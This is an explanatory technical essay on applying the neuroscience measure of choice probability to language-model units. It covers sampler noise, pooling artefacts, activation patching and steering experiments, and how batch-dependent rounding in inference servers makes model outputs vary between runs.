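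The probability that L is at most x is 1/(1 + exp(−x)). This is the logistic distribution, which is symmetric around zero and looks like a normal distribution with heavier tails. Its standard deviation is π/√3, or about 1.81, so that of the decision noise τL is about 1.81 times the temperature. This is about 0.91 at temperature 0.5 and 3.63 at temperature 2. Gumbel-max sampling gives the same result, because the difference between two independent Gumbel noise terms also has a logistic distribution.

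If the experimenter discards trials on which the sampler draws some other token, the remaining trials follow the same rule.

The decision noise is therefore present in every run, but the covariance matrix C is zero because the units do not vary. In the first example, the choice correlation was 0.20 without decision noise. If we add decision noise with σ² fixed at the original value of wᵀCw and shrink every entry of C to one hundredth of its original size, the choice correlation is 0.020 and the choice probability is 0.509. At one ten-thousandth, they are 0.002 and 0.501. Once the decision noise dominates, the choice correlation falls toward zero in proportion to the square root of the size of C.

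When C is exactly zero, the formula gives 0/0, the undefined correlation described in the previous section. The choice probability is then 0.5, the value the sequence approaches.

This limit requires decision noise, because it depends on how large the neural variation is compared with that noise. If σ² were zero, shrinking C by a factor of 100 would reduce the numerator and denominator of the choice correlation by the same factor, leaving it at 0.20. A brain with no decision noise and neurons that barely vary could therefore have the same choice probabilities as a noisy one, as long as the stimulus was balanced closely enough for the tiny fluctuations to decide the outcome.

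Wohrer and Machens describe the opposite extreme, the sensory noise hypothesis, in which noise in sensory neurons is the main limit on an animal's accuracy and decision noise is negligible. Real brains may lie anywhere between that extreme and the language model.

At temperature 1, a language model's logit difference would need a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 between runs to produce a choice probability of 0.55, similar to those in MT, even for a unit that tracked the difference perfectly. This figure is approximate because it comes from Haefner's formula, which assumes normal rather than logistic noise.

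### Feedforward noise or feedback from the decision?

In the standard feedforward model, variation passes only from sensory neurons to the decision. If a neuron happens to fire more on one trial, it pushes the sum towards its preferred choice. Britten and colleagues interpreted their results this way. But a choice probability above one half does not show whether the neuron's activity or the decision came first. The brain has many connections from higher areas back to sensory ones, so a decision that is starting to form could change the activity of the neurons that supplied the evidence.

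Lange and Haefner (2022), in *Task-induced neural covariability as a signature of approximate Bayesian learning and inference*, develop a version of the feedback account. They assume that sensory neurons represent the brain's beliefs about the scene, which combine evidence from the eyes with expectations from elsewhere in the brain. Suppose a monkey must report whether a pattern of stripes is tilted clockwise or counterclockwise. If it starts to believe that the answer is clockwise, it also expects to see features tilted clockwise, and feedback excites the neurons that represent those features. On these trials, the neurons fire more and the monkey answers "clockwise" more often, even though the stimulus has not changed.

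The central argument is that, once the animal has learned the task, a shift in its expectation changes its beliefs about the scene in nearly the same way as a small change in the stimulus would. The neurons that respond most strongly to the difference between the two stimuli should therefore also be the most affected by feedback and have the largest choice probabilities.

The feedforward account can predict this pattern too. Haefner, Gerwinn and colleagues showed that if the brain weights its neurons optimally, a neuron's association with choice is proportional to its sensitivity to the stimulus, so finding this relationship in recordings is weak evidence for either account. The size of the association does not distinguish the two accounts either, because Chicharro and colleagues derived the relationship between choice probability and choice correlation without assuming a direction of influence.

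Evidence from animals that switch between tasks is more useful. Noise is especially harmful when it makes a population of neurons fluctuate as if the stimulus had changed, because no weighting of the neurons can separate it from a real change. In the feedforward account, attention to a task should reduce this kind of noise. Lange and Haefner cite experiments in which the shared fluctuations instead realigned with whichever distinction the animal was judging, as expected from feedback of task-related beliefs. They also cite a conflicting result, and their own contribution is theoretical. They consider the balance between feedforward and feedback causes largely an open question, while Chicharro and colleagues say that experiments have shown a substantial feedback component.

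Sensory neurons and the decision might also vary together because something else affects both. Chicharro and colleagues model a gain that scales the responses of a whole population up or down from one trial to the next. They cite a finding that such fluctuations could explain 75% of the variability in MT neurons' responses to drifting gratings.

None of these routes can produce an association at a language model's decision step, because a unit's value at that step does not vary between runs. The feedforward connections still exist, and changing the value can change the logits.

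Feedback from the token is impossible because the sampler draws it after the network has computed every unit. The network may well start to favor an answer in its middle layers, which would affect units in later layers, but the middle layers favor the same answer to the same degree on every run, including runs on which the sampler draws the other answer.

A common cause would have to change the units from one run to the next. In an ideal deterministic calculation, only a change in the prompt could do that, and the prompt is fixed.

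### Variation without randomness

A deterministic network can have choice probabilities other than 0.5. It can respond differently to the same stimulus if its internal state differs when the stimulus arrives, and the matrix C describes how much responses vary, whatever the cause.

For example, suppose a neuron's response is 10 plus half the activity remaining from the previous trial, and the animal chooses "right" if the response exceeds 12. If the remaining activity is 6, the response is 13 and the animal chooses "right". If it is 2, the response is 11 and the animal chooses "left". The neuron has a choice probability of 1 even though there is no noise, because its response is always higher on "right" trials.

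*Where's the noise?* (Hartmann, Lazar and Triesch, 2014) demonstrates this kind of variability in a larger network. The model consists of simple excitatory and inhibitory neurons with recurrent connections, so their activity at one moment affects their activity at the next. The connections also change with experience according to fixed rules. Although the model is completely deterministic, its responses vary considerably from trial to trial.

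The model also reproduces several features of cortical recordings. Variability falls after a stimulus appears, and activity before the stimulus predicts some of the differences between responses. In recordings, this earlier activity can also predict an animal's decisions. Hartmann and colleagues conclude that much of what looks like noise in the brain may not be random. Their model shows that this is possible, but not how much of the variability in a real brain arises this way, since randomness in ion channels and synapses also contributes.

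An experimenter cannot return a monkey's brain to the same state before each trial. The animal may be more tired or less thirsty than it was an hour ago, its neurons were already active before the stimulus appeared, and previous trials may have changed its connections. The experimenter can start each run of a language model with a fresh context that contains only the prompt. The network's weights do not change while it generates text, and the key-value cache contains only results computed from the current text. Every run therefore starts from the same state, except for the sampler's random number generator.

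If the experimenter instead repeated the question within one conversation, each repetition would follow a different series of earlier answers. The units' activity could then vary between repetitions, much as a monkey's neural activity does when its brain starts each trial in a different state.

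## Does a choice probability of one half mean that a unit plays no part in the choice?

A unit with a choice probability of one half can still affect the choice. The units determine the odds of each answer, and a random draw from those odds selects the answer on each run. Similarly, the weight inside a loaded die is in the same place on every throw, so its position has no association with the number that comes up, but removing the weight changes the odds.

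Choice probability measures whether a unit's fluctuations covary with the choice. To learn whether the unit affects the choice, an experimenter has to change the unit's value and see whether the odds of each choice change.

### How much does one unit shift the odds?

Consider again the unit that has a value of 3.7 on every run of a prompt whose logits are 2.0 for "left" and 1.2 for "right". Suppose it is one of the numbers in the network's final vector, so that its value h contributes to the logit for "left" with some weight a and to the logit for "right" with some weight b. The log-odds of "left" are (z_left − z_right)/τ, and their derivative with respect to h is

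∂(log-odds)/∂h = (a − b)/τ.

If a − b is 0.5 and the temperature is 1, raising the unit by 1 adds 0.5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds of "left" by 1.65. The effect on p, the probability of "left", depends on p's starting value, because p changes at a rate of p(1 − p)(a − b)/τ. This rate is highest when the two answers are equally likely.

| Unit's value | Logit difference | Probability of "left" | Choice probability |
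|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.05 | 0.26 | 0.5 |
| 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.69 | 0.5 |
| 4.7 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 0.5 |

If an experimenter forces the unit to 0 and runs the prompt 1,000 times, about 260 runs will end in "left" instead of 690. The unit is 0 on all 1,000 runs, so its choice probability is still 0.5.

A unit in an earlier layer affects the logits through every later quantity that depends on it. Let y₁, y₂ and so on be the numbers in the final vector, with weights aⱼ and bⱼ for the two logits. The derivative is then

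∂(log-odds)/∂h = (1/τ) Σⱼ (aⱼ − bⱼ) ∂yⱼ/∂h.

Backpropagation, which is also used to train the network, can compute this derivative for every unit at once. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) use derivatives to trace which neurons contribute to an output in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. However, a derivative describes only the effect of small changes. For an earlier unit, it also differs from prompt to prompt because the layers between that unit and the output are nonlinear.

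The experimenter could also make the unit vary. If a coin toss before each run sets the unit to either 3.7 or 4.7, the answer is "left" on 69% of runs at 3.7 and 79% of runs at 4.7, and the choice probability over all runs is 0.56. This is close to the average that Britten and colleagues found in MT. Here the association does show that the unit influences the choice, because the unit's value was set at random and nothing else differed systematically between the two groups of runs.

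### Neurons that predict choices without influencing them

In a brain, a neuron can also have a choice probability above one half without contributing to the choice. In the earlier example of a hundred neurons with shared noise, a neuron with a weight of zero could have a choice probability of about 0.57. Gu, Angelaki and DeAngelis (2014) demonstrated this in a more realistic simulation in *Contribution of correlated noise and selective decoding to choice probability measurements*.

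They studied MSTd, an area of monkey cortex with neurons that respond to heading, the direction in which the animal is moving. The monkey can judge its heading by sight or by the vestibular sense, which uses the inner ear to detect movement. "Congruent" cells prefer the same heading for both senses, while "opposite" cells prefer very different headings for the two. In recordings, opposite cells tend to have choice probabilities above one half when the monkey relies on the vestibular sense and below one half when it relies on sight.

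Gu and colleagues simulated 1,000 neurons with response properties taken from 129 real ones. In one version, the decision ignored the opposite cells, but these cells shared noise with congruent cells that had the same vestibular preference. The opposite cells' average choice probability was still 0.62 in the vestibular task and 0.37 in the visual task.

In a second version, the decision used the opposite cells, reading each one according to its vestibular preference, and the two groups shared essentially no noise. This version also reproduced the pattern, and it fitted other data better. The monkeys could discriminate headings about 2.0 degrees apart by the vestibular sense and 2.1 degrees apart by sight. This version predicted 2.3 and 2.4 degrees, while the version that ignored the opposite cells predicted 2.2 and 1.2. The real opposite cells therefore probably do contribute. Choice probabilities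 in the two single-sense tasks could not have settled this, so Gu and colleagues also needed measurements of shared noise and of the monkeys' accuracy.

Experiments that silence part of the brain show more directly that how well neurons predict a choice can be a poor guide to their role in it. Lakshminarasimhan, Pouget and colleagues (2018), in *Inferring decoding strategies for multiple correlated neural populations*, discuss a heading task in which neurons in area VIP predict a monkey's choices substantially better than neurons in MSTd do. Inactivating MSTd makes the monkey's judgements worse, but inactivating VIP does not.

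This does not prove that the brain ignores VIP. Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues found that the data could be explained by the brain giving VIP either too little weight or too much, depending on the structure of the shared noise. They also point out that the brain may rely more on other areas when one goes silent, so the change in performance may not match what the silenced area normally contributes.

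A neuron in a brain can also influence a decision and have a choice probability of one half. Suppose the choice depends on the sum of one neuron's response and twice a second neuron's response. Both responses have a variance of 1, and their correlation is −0.5. The first neuron's covariance with the sum is 1 × 1 + 2 × (−0.5) = 0, so it has no association with the choice. When it fires more than usual, the second neuron tends to fire less, and the two effects cancel on average. But if an experimenter stimulated the first neuron alone, each extra spike would raise the sum by 1.

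A choice probability other than one half is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a neuron to have a causal role. Chicharro and colleagues note that the measure does not depend on any assumption about how the decision is made. Researchers interpret it causally by adding a model of the decision.

### A false positive from pooling prompts

In an earlier example, pooling two wordings of a question gave a choice probability of 0.65. Pooling can have a similar effect even when the unit has no influence on the answer. Suppose a unit has a value of 1.0 on a prompt that produces answer A 30% of the time, and 2.0 on a prompt that produces A 70% of the time. With 100 runs of each prompt, the expected counts are as follows.

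| Unit's value | Runs ending in A | Runs ending in B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 30 | 70 |
| 2.0 | 70 | 30 |

Within each prompt the unit's value is constant, so its choice probability is 0.5. The pooled data contain 100 × 100 = 10,000 pairs of an A run and a B run. The unit's value is higher on the A run in 70 × 70 = 4,900 pairs and equal on both runs in 30 × 70 + 70 × 30 = 4,200. Counting each tie as half, the pooled choice probability is (4,900 + 2,100)/10,000 = 0.70.

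The stimulus causes this effect, which would be the same for any unit that was more active on the second prompt. A unit that only encoded prompt length would have a choice probability of 0.70 if the second prompt were longer and 0.30 if it were shorter, even if no later calculation used the unit's activation.

A permutation test can make the error look convincing. Shuffling the choices among all 200 runs gives values around 0.5 with a standard deviation of about 0.035, so 0.70 seems highly significant. But shuffling only within each prompt leaves the first prompt with 30 A answers and the second with 70, so every shuffle gives exactly 0.70 and the observed value is not significant.

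Physiologists also pool trials across stimuli to get enough trials. According to Chicharro and colleagues, the resulting "grand" choice probability assumes that a neuron's choice-related activity is separable from its response to the stimulus. Before pooling, Britten and colleagues rescaled the activity within each stimulus by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. This does not work for the language model's unit, because the standard deviation within each prompt is zero. The rescaled activity is (1.0 − 1.0)/0 on the first prompt and (2.0 − 2.0)/0 on the second, and both are undefined.

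Software may return a number anyway. Rounding can make the calculated mean of 100 identical values differ slightly from those values. The deviation and the standard deviation are then equally tiny, so their ratio is either 1 on every run or −1 on every run. If the ratio is −1 for one prompt and 1 for the other, the pooled choice probability is 0.70 again.

Subtracting the mean without dividing makes every pair a tie only if the calculated mean is exact. Tiny rounding errors can still produce a choice probability of 0.70, because the measure depends only on which value in each pair is larger. Comparing choices only within a stimulus avoids the problem. *Distributed Coding of Evidence Accumulation across the Mouse Brain* divided trials into 12 groups by the contrast of the left and right images, compared spike counts between choices within each group, and took a weighted average. For the language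 model, every group would give 0.5, so the average would also be 0.5, whatever the weights.

### Patching and steering

Researchers can measure a unit's influence on a language model's choice by running the same prompt with and without a change to the unit and comparing the log-odds. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) measures the effect of an intervention this way. The method requires no sampling, because the logits give the odds exactly. A researcher with only the sampled answers would need about 170 runs of each version before the change in probability from 0.69 to 0.79 in the first table equalled two standard errors.

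One such change is activation patching, in which the experimenter copies a unit's value from a run on a second prompt and inserts it while the network processes the first. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, used this on questions that take two steps to answer. One question requires identifying the Eiffel Tower's country, France, and then France's capital. Yavuz ran the first step as a separate question, whose answer is "France", and copied the values of 12 neurons from that run into the run on the full question. All the changes were at the last position of the prompt, where the network computes the logits for the answer.

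Without patching, the three small models answered all the questions in the analysis correctly. With patching, the logit for the intermediate answer, such as "France", overtook the logit for the correct one in 28 of 32 cases. Patching 12 random neurons never did this. The median logit change was +4.1 for the intermediate answer and −3.7 for the correct one. If both changes occurred on the same question, the odds of the intermediate answer over the correct one would rise by a factor of about 2,400 at temperature 1.

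These neurons are far from typical, since Yavuz chose them for their large measured or estimated effects on the same question. Part of the effect of patching also comes from disruption and isn't specific to the intermediate answer. When Yavuz copied values from an unrelated two-step question, the correct answer's lead typically shrank by 85% to 92%, though this varied a great deal between questions.

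The choice of replacement value can change the conclusion. In another experiment, Yavuz asked a small model ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%. Replacing their values with those from other capital-city questions had almost no effect, because the values were nearly the same for every question. Like the loaded die's weight, these neurons affected the outcome even though they hardly varied between runs. Zeroing tests whether the answer depends on a unit having roughly its usual value, while patching from another question tests whether the difference in the unit's value between the two questions matters.

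A unit may contribute to the choice when nothing has been removed, even if removing it has no effect. Yavuz cites earlier work in which later layers compensated for removed components, and Lakshminarasimhan and colleagues suspect that other brain areas might compensate in a similar way. Groups of neurons can also be interchangeable. In 17 of the 28 cases where patching reversed the preference, patching either of two non-overlapping sets of neurons was enough to reverse it.

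In a related method called steering, the experimenter adds a fixed list of numbers, the steering vector, to a layer's output. This changes many neurons at once along a chosen direction. The output's position along that direction also counts as a unit here.

In *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked models whether a proposed answer to a question was correct. They took the average difference in a late internal vector between correct and incorrect proposals, and added this direction at an intermediate layer. Each unit of steering raised the log-odds of "Yes" against "No" by 2.39, enough to turn an even split into 92% "Yes". Random directions had essentially no effect. The effect was smaller when the models answered "A" for correct and "B" for incorrect (1.30), and smaller still with the letters swapped (0.46). A direction's influence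 therefore depends on the prompt, as the derivative does.

Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, steered Google's Gemma 3 27B on 500 multiple-choice questions, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. They built the steering vector from 50 other questions that the model had answered correctly. On 25 of these, its best answer was much more probable than abstaining, and on the other 25 the gap was small. They subtracted the average activity for the second group from that for the first. Adding the vector at the highest strength lowered the abstention rate to 7.0%, while subtracting it at the same strength raised the rate to 66.5%.

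The model always gave its most probable answer in this experiment, so repeated runs of a question would all have produced the same choice, and choice probability would have been undefined. Steering still clearly affected the choices. It is less certain that the vector represents confidence, because the contrast that produced it already separated questions by how close the model was to abstaining. Kumaran and colleagues attribute 67% of the effect to a shift in probability from abstaining to the four answers. But a model that always chooses the most probable option cannot switch from abstaining to answering without some shift of this kind.

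Within limits, the log-odds change in proportion to the strength of steering. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, found this with yes-or-no questions about whether a model would make statements typical of a given personality. A formula in which steering has a linear effect on the log-odds predicted the probabilities at steering strengths left out of the fitting, with an average correlation of 0.98. The formula fits averages over many questions better than individual questions, and the relationship breaks down when steering is too strong. According to the theoretical analysis in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026), very strong steering can concentrate nearly all the probability on a few tokens. An experimenter who wants to measure a unit's normal influence should therefore use small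 changes and check that doubling the change doubles the effect.

### Graded prompts and varied wording

An experimenter can also learn which units carry the evidence by varying the prompt in steps, as Britten and colleagues varied coherence. For instance, the number of dots described as moving left might increase from 55 of 100 in one prompt to 60 in the next. Suppose the unit with a slope of 0.5 rises from 3.7 to 4.1 between these prompts, while the logit difference rises from 0.8 to 1.4. At temperature 1, the unit accounts for roughly 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2 of the 0.6 increase, or a third. For small steps, the contributions of every number in a layer's output, at every position, add up to approximately the whole change.

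A unit whose activity rises with the evidence but whose slope is zero contributes nothing to the change in the odds, and its association with the answers comes entirely from the stimulus. A unit with a large slope but constant activity also contributes nothing to that change, though it may still have a large effect on the odds for every prompt.

Varying the wording while keeping the evidence the same is closer to what physiologists do when they hold a stimulus fixed. In *Revealing nonlinear neural decoding by analyzing choices*, Yang, Walker and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sources of variation in neurons' responses. One is internal noise, which remains when the stimulus is exactly the same. The other is "nuisance variables", features of the stimulus that are irrelevant to the task, such as the lighting when an animal judges the color of a surface. A language model has no internal noise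 at the decision step, but an experimenter can vary the nuisance variables by describing the same dots in many ways.

The experimenter would then correlate the unit's value with the logit difference across wordings. Both quantities now vary, so the correlation is defined, and the sampler does not affect it. The sample size is the number of wordings, because repeating a wording gives the same two numbers. A correlation near zero has a standard error of about 0.33 with 10 wordings and about 0.10 with 100.

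This correlation is open to the same objection as choice probability in brains. Yang and colleagues note that a neuron's choice-related activity may only reflect its correlation with other neurons that the brain does use. A unit that responds to politeness could correlate with the logit difference across wordings without affecting it, so the experimenter would still need to patch the unit to find out whether it has an effect.

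Each answer also needs to mean the same thing under every wording. When Jang and colleagues gave models the same input with different instructions, much of the difference in internal activity lay along a few directions, typically eight. A weighted sum of activity that distinguished correct from incorrect proposals had an area under the ROC curve of 0.815 when the question was "Is the proposed answer correct?" and 0.650 when it was "Is the proposed answer incorrect?" Removing the weighted sum's component along those directions raised the second figure to 0.802. If some wordings asked whether the dots moved left and others whether they moved right, a unit could correlate with "yes" in one set and "no" in the other, and pooling the two could hide its association with the direction of motion.

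## When do real inference systems break the rule?

On a server that handles many users at once, the same prompt can produce slightly different unit values from run to run, because rounding in the arithmetic can depend on how many other requests the server is processing. These differences arise before the logits, so they can change the odds of each answer, and a unit that varies with them can have a choice probability other than 0.5. The effect is usually very small at ordinary temperatures, but at zero temperature the rounding differences alone can determine the answer.

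### Why does rounding depend on other requests?

A computer stores each number with a limited number of digits, so the order in which it adds numbers can change the total. Suppose it keeps three significant digits and adds 1,000, 4 and 4. Working from the left, it gets 1,004, which rounds to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. If it adds the two 4s first, it gets 8 and then 1,008, which rounds to 1,010.

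Language models often run in bfloat16 (BF16), a 16-bit format that keeps only two to three significant decimal digits, and a forward pass contains many sums with thousands of terms. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a September 2025 post by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, explains why the order of addition changes. A server groups requests into a batch and processes them together on a graphics processor with many cores. When the batch is large, each core can compute whole sums by itself. When it is small, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum across several cores and adds the partial totals at the end. The terms are the same, but adding them in a different order changes the rounding, so the last digits of the result may differ.

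According to Thinking Machines Lab, a typical forward pass contains no operation whose result depends on which core finishes first, so the server's calculation is deterministic for a given batch. It seems random to a user only because the user cannot see or control the other requests. The lab's test program repeats the same matrix multiplication 1,000 times and checks that every bit matches. This account contradicts another common explanation, that results vary because the cores finish in an unpredictable order. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives that explanation, attributing the order of addition to how the processor schedules its work.

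*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (Cankaya, 2026) compared repeated runs on several kinds of graphics processor. With the hardware, software, number format and batch size fixed, the runs matched bit for bit, except for some models with integer weights. For those models, one piece of software let cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finished. Changing the number of other requests in the batch often changed the results, but changing their wording never did.

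In some mixture-of-experts models, the content of other requests can affect a unit's value. Each layer of these models contains many small networks, called experts, and a router sends each token to only a few of them. Some systems limit how many tokens an expert can accept, and *Buffer Overflow in Mixture of Experts* (2024) describes a limit shared by all the tokens in a batch. If another user's tokens fill an expert first, our token may have to skip that expert, which could change a unit's value far more than rounding does. Developers often use such limits in training, but *Capacity-Aware Inference* (2025) proposes them for running models too, because an overloaded expert delays the whole batch.

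### The Thinking Machines experiment

Thinking Machines Lab gave a large Qwen model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0, generating 1,000 tokens each time. The model produced 80 different texts, the most common of which appeared 78 times. An ideal calculation would have produced the same text every time.

All 1,000 texts were identical for the first 102 tokens, including the words "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At the next token, 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". The prefix was the same in every run, so the difference must have come from the calculation.

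The company then replaced the standard kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the processor) with batch-invariant ones, which add the terms for each request in the same order whatever the batch size. With these kernels, all 1,000 texts were identical. In a separate speed test, a smaller model took 26 seconds to generate 1,000 short texts with the standard software and 42 seconds with the improved deterministic version.

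Later systems have reduced this slowdown. *Detent* (Xin, Feng and colleagues, 2026) keeps many of the fast kernels and holds constant only the settings that would otherwise change with the batch. It takes 1.04 to 1.17 times as long per token as standard software, compared with 1.67 to 10.3 times for existing deterministic modes. *BlockLock* (2026) instead keeps the batch shape constant, which adds 5.4% to 6.9% to the running time.

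Some methods make the text repeatable but not the unit activations. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) describes one such system, *LLM-42* (2026), which generates tokens with fast, nondeterministic kernels, periodically checks them against a deterministic recalculation, and rolls back if they disagree. Activations recorded during the fast pass could still vary between runs that produce the same text.

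In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) object to making identical output the default goal, because a single repeatable answer hides the range of answers a model might give. But batch-invariant kernels do not require zero temperature. At temperature 1, the sampler would still produce both "left" and "right" answers from identical logits, and every unit at the decision step would have a choice probability of exactly 0.5.

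### How large is the effect at temperature 1?

Suppose the two answers are about equally likely and rounding makes the logit difference Δ vary between runs with a standard deviation of 0.01. The sampler's noise has a standard deviation of 1.81 at temperature 1, so the choice correlation is 0.01/1.81, or 0.0055. Haefner's approximation then gives a choice probability of about 0.5025 for the logit difference.

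That approximation assumes normal noise, but we can also work with the sampler's logistic noise directly. When Δ is close to zero, the probability of "left" is approximately ½ + Δ/(4τ). Putting this into the definition of choice probability gives

CP ≈ ½ + E|Δ₁ − Δ₂|/(4τ),

where Δ₁ and Δ₂ are the logit differences on two random runs. If Δ is normally distributed with standard deviation s, the average gap between two runs is 2s/√π, or about 1.13s. With s = 0.01 and τ = 1, the choice probability is 0.5028.

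An experimenter would need about 168,000 evenly split runs for the difference between 0.5028 and 0.5 to equal two standard errors. Even then, about half of the experiments would miss the effect. Most units would be even harder to distinguish from chance. A unit whose fluctuations had a correlation of 0.1 with those of the logit difference would have a choice probability of about 0.5003 and would require about 100 times as many runs.

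The assumed value of 0.01 is realistic for one number format. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, ran the same texts through a small Qwen model alone and in a batch of 32, and measured how much the gap between the two highest logits changed. The table shows the standard deviation of this change over 32,640 decision steps. The last two columns show the formula's results, assuming the logit difference varies by the same amount between runs of one prompt.

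| Number format | Standard deviation of the change | Choice probability of the logit difference | Runs needed for two standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP32 (32-bit) | 0.000012 | 0.500003 | about 110 billion |
| FP16 (16-bit) | 0.0105 | 0.503 | about 150,000 |
| BF16 (16-bit) | 0.084 | 0.524 | about 2,400 |

FP16 and BF16 both use 16 bits, but BF16 uses fewer of them for a number's significant digits, so its rounding errors are eight times larger. An experimenter who uses BF16 might therefore detect unit–choice covariation in a few thousand runs.

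This is only a rough guide, because variation across many decision steps differs from variation across repeated runs of one prompt. For one prompt, the logit difference may take only a few values, one for each order of addition. Suppose half the runs use one batch size and half use another, and the second raises the logit difference by 0.0625, the smallest nonzero change that Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty measured in BF16. Two random runs then differ by 0.0625 half the time, so the logit difference has a choice probability of about 0.508. But about half of the changes they measured were exactly zero. If a prompt's logit difference did not change, its choice probability would be exactly 0.5 even though the batch size varied.

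The size of the effect depends on the system. In *Factorized Context Attention* (2026), increasing the batch size from one to eight changed the scores of answer options by a median of 0.25. A change of that size in the logit difference would give a choice probability of about 0.53 if half the runs used each batch size. By contrast, Cooper and colleagues found that across BF16 runs on a single type of processor, the gap between the top two logits was identical at 95% to 99% of positions. Between different types of processor, the gap changed by a median of 0.063. A service that splits requests between processor types could therefore produce covariation even if the batch size never changed.

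A prompt that divides the answers evenly also makes their probabilities most sensitive to rounding. In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) ran each test prompt 50 times alongside randomly selected questions. The logits varied by similar amounts whether a token was likely or unlikely, but the probabilities varied noticeably only when they were well away from 0 and 1. The p(1 − p) factor from the previous section explains the difference.

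Rounding also makes false positives possible, because once a unit's value varies, its estimated choice probability can differ from 0.5 by chance. With 1,000 evenly split runs, the standard error of that estimate is about 0.018. These errors are not independent across units, because a change in batch size can shift thousands of units at once. If the sampler happened to draw "left" more often while the server was busy, many units could falsely seem to predict the choice.

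### At temperature 0, rounding decides

At temperature 0 the sampler adds no noise. If the logit difference is far from zero, rounding cannot change its sign, so every run gives the same answer and choice probability is undefined. If the two logits are nearly tied, rounding may put "left" ahead on some runs and "right" ahead on others. Every "left" run then has a higher logit difference than every "right" run, so the logit difference has a choice probability of 1, however small the variation is.

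At the 103rd token of the Feynman answers, the logits of the two continuations must have changed order between runs, because a sampler that always picks the highest logit could not otherwise have produced both. Thinking Machines Lab did not report the logits, but the difference between the two would have separated the 992 runs from the 8 perfectly.

Yuan and colleagues report a BF16 run in which "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" had 43.91%. In another run with the same preceding text, "have" had 46.65% and "know" had 46.64%. The logit difference, calculated as the log of the probability ratio, fell from about 0.125 to almost zero. That change is one rounding step for BF16 logits of the size described in *Factorized Context Attention*, and it was enough to change the chosen token.

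Individual units can also have large choice probabilities in this case. If a unit's rounding fluctuations correlate at 0.5 with those of the logit difference, Haefner's approximation gives a choice probability of about 0.73, well above the average in MT. As under the sensory noise hypothesis, there is no decision noise to weaken the association.

Between these extremes, the effect grows as the temperature falls. With the same variation of 0.01 in the logit difference, the choice probability is 0.503 at temperature 1 and 0.528 at temperature 0.1.

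Near-ties are uncommon at any one token, but long texts often contain them. Cooper and colleagues found that about 1% of positions were within 0.1 of a tie and about one in 10,000 were within 0.001. Yuan and colleagues ran a reasoning model at temperature 0 on 12 combinations of processor type, processor count and batch size. In BF16, more than 90% of the answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

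### Drawing many tokens from one forward pass

An experimenter who only needs many samples of the decision token can avoid the problem by running the network once, saving the unit values and logits, and drawing 1,000 tokens from the resulting probabilities. Every trial then has the same unit values, so the kernels and the other requests can't make them vary between trials.

Sampling repeatedly from a single stored pass satisfies the assumption of a fixed calculation by design. Sending the prompt to a server 1,000 times also produces a list of "left" and "right" answers, but it satisfies the assumption only if the server repeats the calculation exactly.

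### Networks with randomness inside

Some systems deliberately add randomness before the last layer. The proof does not cover them because their units can vary between runs even with perfect arithmetic.

One example is a network that keeps dropout on while generating text, which researchers sometimes do to estimate the model's uncertainty. The unit from the earlier example normally has a value of 3.7 and adds 0.5 to the log-odds of "left" for each unit of activity. If dropout sets it to zero on 10% of runs and, as is standard, divides its value by 0.9 on the others to preserve the average, the unit is either 0 or 4.11, and the probability of "left" is 0.26 or 0.73 respectively. If nothing else varies, the unit's choice probability is about 0.60. This association does show that the unit influences the choice, as with the coin toss in the previous section.

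Other systems add random numbers to a layer's output, for instance to make a model less sensitive to small changes in its input. The units after that layer vary, and so do the logits if the noise reaches them. The standard model from neuroscience then applies, with a nonzero covariance matrix C. Units in earlier layers are still constant and have choice probabilities of 0.5.

Diffusion language models can also break the rule. Many start with a text that is all blanks and fill it in over several passes, often choosing several tokens at once. The random choices in one pass become part of the input to the next, so the units in later passes can differ between runs. If the answer is filled in during a later pass, its probability may depend on those earlier choices. The proof applies to a single pass only if the partly completed text is the same in every run and the pass itself is deterministic.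 Some diffusion models instead start from random vectors, so their units can vary from the first pass.

### Checking the activations

An experimenter can test whether a system follows the rule by saving the units and logits at the decision step on every run and checking whether they are equal bit for bit. Comparing the stored bits is more reliable than comparing printed decimals, because two values that both print as 3.700 may differ in later digits. For large recordings, the program can save and compare checksums instead, which are short codes computed from all the bits.

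The program should also save the exact prompt tokens. Cooper and colleagues found that the standard template for one Llama model inserted the current date, so runs on different days received different prompts. The effect of this difference looked like a hardware effect until they held the date constant.

| Result of the comparison | Consequence for the token drawn at that step |
|---|---|
| All units and logits match | Every unit that was saved has a choice probability of exactly 0.5 |
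| Some units differ, but all logits match | Units have no real association with the choice, though estimates may differ from 0.5 by chance |
| Some logits differ | Units can have a real association with the choice |

In the last case, the experimenter can group the runs by their logits and compare choices only within each group. Any remaining association is due to chance or to a fault in the random number generator.

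The check should use the same prompt length and range of batch sizes as the experiment. Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty found that one model's logit gaps were identical across the batch sizes they tested for 512-token texts. For 384-token texts, more than half of the gaps changed when they ran the text in a batch of 8 or 16 instead of alone, but none changed in a batch of 32. They also ran each text alone twice, which shows whether the system produces the same result with the same batch. If those two runs differ, the experimenter should look for a changed prompt, active dropout or a kernel that adds numbers in an unpredictable order.

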